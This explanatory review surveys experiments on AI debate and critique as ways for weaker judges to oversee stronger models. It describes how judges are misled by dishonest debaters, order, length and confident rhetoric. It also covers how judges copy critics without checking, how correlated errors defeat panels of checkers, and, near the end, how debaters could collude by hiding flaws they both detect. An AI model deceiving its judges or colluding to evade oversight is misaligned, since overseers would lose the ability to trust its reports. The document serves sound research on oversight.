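Judges' skill and motivation are harder to rule out as explanations. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard and told them the right answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges from 30, partly for the quality of their explanations. The one-turn judges were paid by the question and typically spent about a minute on each. But the two-turn experiment also used selected judges and tried two sets of incentives. When the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained on 20–26% of questions instead of 7–8%, and the arguments still had no significant effect.

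Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong.

### Debates about contested claims

People often have strong opinions about public health, but not about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and could cite reference sources. Each judge gave an opinion before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

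Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time.

These results support the earlier finding that people judge better after a debate than after consultancy with an assigned side, and debate's lead is again 10 points. The 7-point gain over the judges' own opinions is much smaller than the 28-point gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment, though these judges already knew something about the subject. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views but by only 4.7 among sceptical judges, and the smaller lead could be chance (*p* = 0.2). Sceptical judges improved from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate, but they also improved after consultancy.

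Carro and colleagues tested 507 people under five protocols, on scientific developments that few of them knew about. The debaters had no hidden document. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is weaker support for debate than it looks, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

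Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3% in Carro and colleagues' experiment and to 95–98% in Khan and colleagues' experiment with the hidden stories. But when Carro and colleagues' judges discussed a debate with one another after seeing it, their accuracy barely changed.

### Better reasoning or better quotations?

The gains on hidden stories might come from the debaters finding the right passage rather than from the judge checking their reasoning. If so, a search engine that returned the same passage might be as useful as a debate.

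Khan and colleagues' own results support this objection. In one test, they gave a model judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side, which needs to explain away what the story says. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that quotations improved people's accuracy and arguments did not.

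In a study by Michael and colleagues, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%, yet judges did better after debates. The researchers suggest that judges can give some weight to a debater's claim when a well-informed opponent has failed to refute it. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge needs more evidence to believe a claim.

This reply shows that debate's advantage doesn't come from revealing more of the story, but it could still come from revealing parts that are more useful. A dishonest consultant can quote at length about the alien ship and leave out the sentence about questioning and examining the passengers, which an opponent in a debate would quote immediately. Judges' mistakes also suggest that the choice of quotations matters most. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen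 its quotations badly.

An opponent who finds what the other side left out is still valuable. For example, a critic could show the reader of a consultant's report the survey responses that contradict it, which the reader might not find without knowing what to search for. But the experiments give much better evidence for this benefit than for the idea that hearing two sides helps a judge decide whether reasons support a conclusion. The quotations-only test with a fully hidden story used a model judge, though, and people may get more out of arguments than models do. Some questions need arguments, since the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts.

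Some readers of Khan and colleagues' paper objected that hiding the story from the judge tests only a difference in knowledge. Dan Valentine, one of its authors, agreed that debate needed testing in other areas. The team had tried debates without hidden information and found no benefit. Valentine said this was because models weaker than GPT-4 were poor judges, and when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, the transcripts seemed to add noise to its decisions. He thought these failures were weak evidence against debate, because the team had tried for only a few weeks and had not trained any models. He proposed repeating the test once GPT-5 existed, on questions that it answered much better than GPT-4. He said he would think less of debate if GPT-5's debates didn't make GPT-4 more accurate on those questions.

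## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but reasons less well?

The test Valentine proposed involves only a capability gap. The debaters can't help by finding a passage the judge hasn't seen, so they have to help it reason.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind in 2024. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave the judge two answers to each, the right one and a wrong one picked at random. For three of the sets, they hid an article from the judge. They hid nothing for the other six, which covered college subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, questions that tend to lead models to false answers, and questions about images.

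Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the debating and consulting, usually over three rounds. Four models acted as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy with an assigned side on every type of task, but that baseline is easy to beat. Compared with the judge answering alone, the results on text questions with nothing hidden were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with the judge alone |
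|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues set aside the first and last rows. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. Of the two remaining judges, one improved. A *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of several comparisons. On questions about images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference either.

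The same debaters did help when the judge couldn't see the article. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge who can read the whole problem depends less on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when the article was hidden, but made little difference when the judge could see everything. The researchers also suspect that models are unfamiliar with judging debates because developers train and select them to answer questions directly. They suggest training models as judges before concluding that debate doesn't work.

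Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, and whether debaters spoke in turn or at the same time made little difference. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech made the debaters more persuasive without making the judges more accurate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both the judge and the debaters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using one of the same question sets. The judge's success rose with its general capability, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This is encouraging for a developer who can build a specialised judge, but the experiment assumed that the debaters would argue against each other in earnest.

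### Which mistakes debate prevents

Judges can make different kinds of mistakes under two protocols even when their average accuracy is similar. Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which the model again argues for the answer it thinks is right, but an opponent must defend the other answer. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, they were about equally accurate under both protocols.

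Their errors were different, though. Judges usually accepted a wrong answer the consultant had picked, but were much more likely to reject one a debater had picked, because they had heard the case against it. Judges in open debate also rejected somewhat more right answers, but this is a good tradeoff if the verdicts are going to serve as training rewards.

The opponent in open debate has to object even when the answer is right. A critic that is free to agree might avoid some of the false rejections, and Elasky and colleagues built their experiments around this idea.

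### Five pairs of models

Elasky and Nakasako's first results, reported in February 2026, showed debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In these debates, both models could choose their own positions. They also tried having both models propose a solution, but gave this up because a model judged only on its own answer has no reason to engage with the other's.

The May 2026 paper by Elasky and colleagues uses proposer-critic debate instead. The critic first takes a position on the solution, then the two models make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge gives its verdict. The baseline is open consultancy.

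The researchers used 976 programming problems from coding competitions and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to work out an abstract rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden target. On programming problems, the critic might give an input for which the program returns the wrong output. On puzzles, it might propose a different rule or point to a grid that the proposer's rule doesn't fit. The judge can check these objections using the material it already has.

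The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
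| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, and the changes for the other two could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's results after consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

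Most of debate's benefit came from catching wrong answers. For the three judges that improved, debate cut the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while the false rejection rate hardly changed. Judges that heard only the proposer's defence became more willing to accept its answer, whether or not it was right, and the critic gave them specific reasons to reject it. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it tended to reject right answers when it saw them without any argument. The largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more right answers.

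In the comments on the researchers' post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael questioned the use of macro-F1, which favours a judge that balances its verdicts. If consultancy makes a judge accept nearly everything, debate could score higher just by making the judge accept less often, even if all its verdicts were guesses.

Elasky and colleagues tested this with the larger Qwen pair. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at these acceptance rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points they observed. For the three judges that improved, balanced accuracy, which is 50% for any guesser, also rose by 13 to 14 points, and plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11.

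### One critique was enough

To find out which part of the debate helped, Elasky and colleagues removed the speeches after the critic's first statement. Each judge then saw only the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. The three judges that benefited from debate did as well with this version as with the full exchange, and reached the same verdict on 94–99% of answers.

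Kenton and colleagues found a similar result when they compared one round of debate with three. The gain in these experiments therefore comes from critique, and it doesn't support the idea that a long exchange narrows a dispute until a weak judge can settle it. Replies may still be useful in other settings, such as when a critic invents a flaw that the proposer could refute. The critics here seldom invented flaws. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles, and the proposer has no reason to correct a critic that wrongly agrees with it.

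An independent critic also seems to help the judge more than extra advocacy does. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, to match the computation used in a debate, and report that debate still did better.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the successful and unsuccessful pairs by two conditions:

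- The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check, instead of summarising them as testimony.

For the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw the answer but no arguments. The critic scored higher in the three successful pairs. It scored slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

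Checking an answer was easier than producing one for every pair, so that alone doesn't explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. Models that solved 60–74% of problems alone could classify answers correctly 76–91% of the time. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judge was apparently also better at checking answers than producing them, and could check them about as well as the critic could.

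The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the results either. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. A weak solver can still be a useful judge if the critic gives it something it can check.

To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The three successful judges had done so in 88–100% of cases after a full consultancy and 91–100% after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% to 31% when a critic joined, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. When these two judges saw only the critic's opening statement, the shares were 16% and 25% respectively. For the programming problems, these figures come from samples of about 20 transcripts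 for each kind of verdict.

Judges also have to check competently. Elasky and colleagues found that the unsuccessful judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. This may help explain why Kenton and colleagues' judges did no better, and often worse, when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that these weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters', which was better.

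### Did the successful judges really check?

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, and a judge that always copied the critic's verdict would do just as well. But copying would not explain why the other two pairs failed, because a judge that copies a better critic improves without checking anything.

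Copying becomes a problem when the critic is wrong. In a later analysis, Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

| Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
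| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B showed its own working in almost every transcript the researchers reviewed, yet it was less accurate than chance when its critic was wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the answers a good critic gets wrong are probably the hardest ones. But the researchers concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", even though they had been instructed to verify the solution and be critical of both sides.

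The judge and the critic also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may have shared blind spots. A judge from another developer might catch errors that this critic misses, or it might follow the critic's explanations less well. Elasky and colleagues think shared blind spots are the more likely problem and planned to test this with mixed pairs.

Michael also objected that a critic that is free to agree is not an adversary. He thought the protocol sounded like "a scaffolded grader", a system that prompts models in several steps to produce a better mark. The authors agreed that their form of debate was not adversarial. Their results show how well a judge does with a critic that is trying to be accurate. Debate as a safety method also has to work when one of the models would benefit from misleading the judge, and a judge that copies its critic offers no protection against that.

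### Is there a capability threshold?

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The pairs that benefited were also the more capable ones, so some other difference between strong and weak models could explain the benefit.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their post and added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. They now describe the pattern partly as a capability threshold that varies by subject. Judges above the threshold verify the critic's claims, while those below it only summarise them. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each amount of argument it saw, where "Defence" is the proposer's case for its own answer.

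| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
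| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The paper compares full debate with full consultancy, the "answer and defence" column, and counts five successes out of eight. One is the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, though the same pair had failed on code. If a threshold explained these results, gpt-oss-20B would have to be above it in one subject and below it in the other.

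Compared with the "answer only" column, debate helped the same three pairs as before, by 5 to 19 points, and did not help gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B in either subject. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 with the answer alone and 0.746 after a full debate. Debate beat consultancy there because the proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected this. The larger Qwen pair gained only about 5 points on mathematics, or 7 with a single critique, compared with its 15-point lead over consultancy.

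These results fit the first condition as well as they fit a threshold. The conditions are more useful to a developer, who can measure directly whether the critic is better than the judge. A threshold that changes from subject to subject can't be known in advance for a new kind of task.

### Letting the models settle it

If weak judges struggle to choose between opposing arguments, the models could try to resolve their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Two models from different developers answer independently, and the researchers keep only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. In each round, the models identify the *crux*, the premise or step they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, then a weaker judge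 reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

In the version of debate used for comparison, the models are not allowed to change their positions. The table shows the average accuracy for two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of questions. The last row shows the accuracy of the stronger model's original answers.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
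| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, judges scored 62.1% after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Most of debate's large apparent improvement over the judge alone comes from narrowing the choice to two answers. One of the two was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%. These judges apparently couldn't tell which side had the better argument. In eight of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judges, they did better when the two models made their cases separately.

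Disagreement resolution avoids the problem by leaving the judge little to decide. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and in a check, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore measures how often the models persuaded each other of the truth. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to do so. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its moves, sometimes abandoning a correct one, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude. The judges would have done better by always accepting Claude's original answer.

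The paper's theory explains why a stronger judge has less to gain. Leaving out small error terms, the judge's accuracy after disagreement resolution is

share of questions where the models agree on the truth + *q* × share where they still disagree,

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two opposing arguments. In a debate the models always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is just *q*. Suppose the models always reach agreement and are right 65% of the time. A judge with *q* = 0.5 would improve from 50% to 65% by letting them settle the question. A judge with *q* = 0.8 would fall from 80% to 65%.

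The experiment followed this pattern. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The researchers had no comparable test with the other pair.

When both models settle on a wrong answer, a judge this trusting cannot notice. The paper calls this an *agreement trap*, and assumes that the models are generally honest and follow their instructions. A developer who already trusts two models that much may find disagreement resolution useful for combining their answers, but it does not give a weak judge a way to check a model it distrusts.

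### What to test before using debate

The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends an audit before anyone uses debate to supply rewards on a new kind of task. The audit should establish whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. A developer could do this with a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong:

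1. The judge labels each answer from the problem and the answer alone.
2. The critic labels the same answers. If it accepts as many wrong ones as the judge does, it is unlikely to help.
3. The judge labels them again after reading one critique of each, and the developer compares both error rates with those in step 1.
4. The developer looks separately at the cases where the critic was wrong, to see how often the judge followed it.

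The last step needs enough wrong critiques to give a reliable figure, but a good critic makes few mistakes. The developer can produce more wrong critiques by instructing a model to argue against right answers and for wrong ones. If the judge's score falls sharply on these, the developer is relying on the critic rather than the judge, and could save money by using the critic's verdict directly.

Suppose the sample contains 100 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 40 of them on its own, 20 after reading honest critiques, and 70 after reading misleading ones. Debate would then halve the false acceptance rate for a developer with an honest critic but nearly double it for one with a dishonest critic.

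The audit also depends on correct labels. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of programming and mathematics problems because the answer keys were too often wrong. On one of them, BigCodeBench, the debates revealed tests that didn't match the instructions given to the programmer.

Good labels are scarcest for open-ended work such as research, where developers most need help with judging, and success on code is a poor guide to success on such work. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports little to no benefit from debate over a lone judge when models audited AI safety research for sabotage. For tasks like this, developers can plant flaws in sound work and use those as labels, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries, but this only tests the critic and the judge on the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

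## When does added argument make a judge less accurate?

Carro and colleagues, whose human judges became more accurate after debate, also showed the same debates to model judges. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, picked the true one of two statements 72% of the time before the debate and 48% of the time afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.068), while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues point out that these judges probably knew many of the facts from their training data. A judge who can't read the story being debated starts near 50%, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

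Arguments can replace a judge's own knowledge instead of adding to it. If a judge is right 85% of the time on its own but only 60% of the time when it relies on the arguments, it becomes less accurate the more often it relies on them.

### Research that confirms the first answer

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On the factual questions, people who ended up right had taken 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all.

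They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted whatever the model said. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 47.5% alone. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, better than either alone, although the person never evaluated anything the model said. If the model improves to 98%, the pair scores 98.6%, but the person still accepts every wrong answer the model gives to questions they can't answer themselves.

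The turn counts don't prove that people did this, since they may have asked more about harder questions. But the pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories, where nobody could have known the answers in advance.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The arguments seem to have restored some of the lost accuracy, but people would have done as well by accepting every answer the model gave.

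In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested they look into. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have done by accepting every answer.

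The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but the evidence is weak if a search would probably miss an error. Suppose a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should become 79% sure. But searches that expose an error should reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

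Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. The list was also a poor guide, since experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help a layperson find the right answer.

A study can therefore show that assistance raises people's scores without showing that they can evaluate the assistant. The study should also compare those people with someone who always accepts the model's answer, and count how many of the model's errors they catch. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had done better than judges using open consultancy with a frontier model. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, debate had outperformed only consultancy with assigned sides. However, Recchia and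 colleagues tested simple forms of help, so their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

### A few fact checks can be worse than none

One possible remedy is to let the judge check some facts. An experiment from April 2026 tested this using page-long descriptions of three fictional continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a description and debated questions about it for three rounds, with one defending a wrong answer. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could query another model, called the *oracle*, about whether the text supported a statement. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

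The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, depending on how many questions the judge could ask.

| Judge | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

With two questions, the dishonest debater won 7.5 percentage points more often against either judge than with none.

About 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes began with a statement from the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the oracle answered "no", which undermined the honest side. In about 80% of its new mistakes, the weaker judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support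 for the whole argument.

Asking more questions seemed to help, since the stronger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20. But that result covers only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others, so the true error rate could easily be as high as about 7%. The experiment didn't test a more reliable oracle, which might prevent many of the stronger judge's mistakes. The dishonest debaters also almost never fooled the stronger judge when it had no facts, so checking had little room to improve its accuracy and a lot of room to reduce it.

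Even a judge that checks the evidence itself can be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to a new system. A false note from a supposed expert still led the judge to fail the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

### Order, length, confidence and familiar text

Gemma's poor result after debate came mainly from the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Carro and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4. Order also affected stronger judges less in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), in which judges compared pairs of answers. Swapping the answers changed 32% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's verdicts, but 12–15% of those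 of the stronger MiniMax models.

The usual remedy is to present every case in both orders. This cancels the advantage of going first, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which side is right. Averaged over both orders, Gemma was right 47.5% of the time, about the same as chance. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of 12 model judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. A developer can at least discard the verdicts that changed or send those cases to another judge.

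People may have the same weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each one, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

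The study's main test measured how rhetoric affects verdicts. The researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or dwell on the information that judges had heard first. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

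Readers who could tell which side had used the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other readers. Warning judges about such rhetoric might therefore help, but only 30% of readers could tell which side had used it. Readers also answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it. Liu and colleagues propose checklists for judges but did not test them.

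Model judges also tend to favour longer answers. Those in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, while people chose it 60.2% of the time on the same comparisons. Because some longer answers are better, a cleaner test is to add padding with no content. On that test, *When the Judge Changes* reports a bias score of 0.547 for its smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in online debates less accurately when the arguments were long, but worked examples with reasoning steps reduced the problem.

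An honest debater should admit uncertainty, but judges may penalise this. When models scored job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap, though some models still preferred confident answers, or came to prefer them more strongly.

A judge's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because a model may rate its own answer highly because it is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally poor ones from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of apparent self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Some of the preference may still be real. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*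 (2026), models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, even after corrections for answer order and generous scoring. Hiding which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%.

This bias can't favour either side when both debaters are copies of one model. It matters more when a judge chooses between a critic from its own model family and a proposer from another developer.

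### When the models share a mistake

Careful presentation doesn't help if the proposer, critic and judge all make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

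Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the checkers' false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false claims. The other rows of the table show the results for correlated errors. The values 0.26 (for models from different families) and 0.36 (for models from the same family) are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations.

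| Second checker | Correlation | False claims both accept, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 40 |
| Different family | 0.26 | 82 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 98 |
| Same family, half the error rate | 0.36 | 63 |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 1 | 200 |

A second checker is still useful, because one alone would accept 200 of the false claims. But because the checkers' errors are correlated, at least twice as many false claims get past both as would if their errors were independent. Switching to a different family prevents 16 of these errors, while halving the second checker's error rate prevents 35. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing families. Joint false acceptances fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

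Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With a correlation of φ = 0.391 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and an independent one. Many of the sentences were so ambiguous that people disagreed about them too, but Kohli found a similar result on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

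A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A debate could do better in principle, because a model that spots an error can point it out. Carro and colleagues' panels offer some support for this. When seven judges from a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, and requiring three copies of Claude to agree made them significantly less accurate. The mixed judges also had different personas in their instructions, so their gain may not come from the mix of models.

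Some errors shared by two models are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This check misses cases where both accept only the false statement, because that looks the same as both accepting only the true one. The researchers also trained a detector on the models' activations. Given one false and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64–66% on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

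### Collusion between debaters

Models can share a mistake that none of them detects. In *collusion*, both debaters detect a flaw and neither mentions it. Copies of one model might collude without communicating, because each could predict what the other would do.

Training two models with zero-sum rewards should discourage them from colluding. Suppose a coder model leaves a security hole in a program and a reviewer model finds it. If the reviewer doesn't report the hole, the coder scores 1 and the reviewer −1. If the reviewer reports it, the scores are reversed. No agreement can raise both scores, because they always add up to zero. The models could agree to take turns winning, but whichever one was due to lose would score higher by breaking the agreement.

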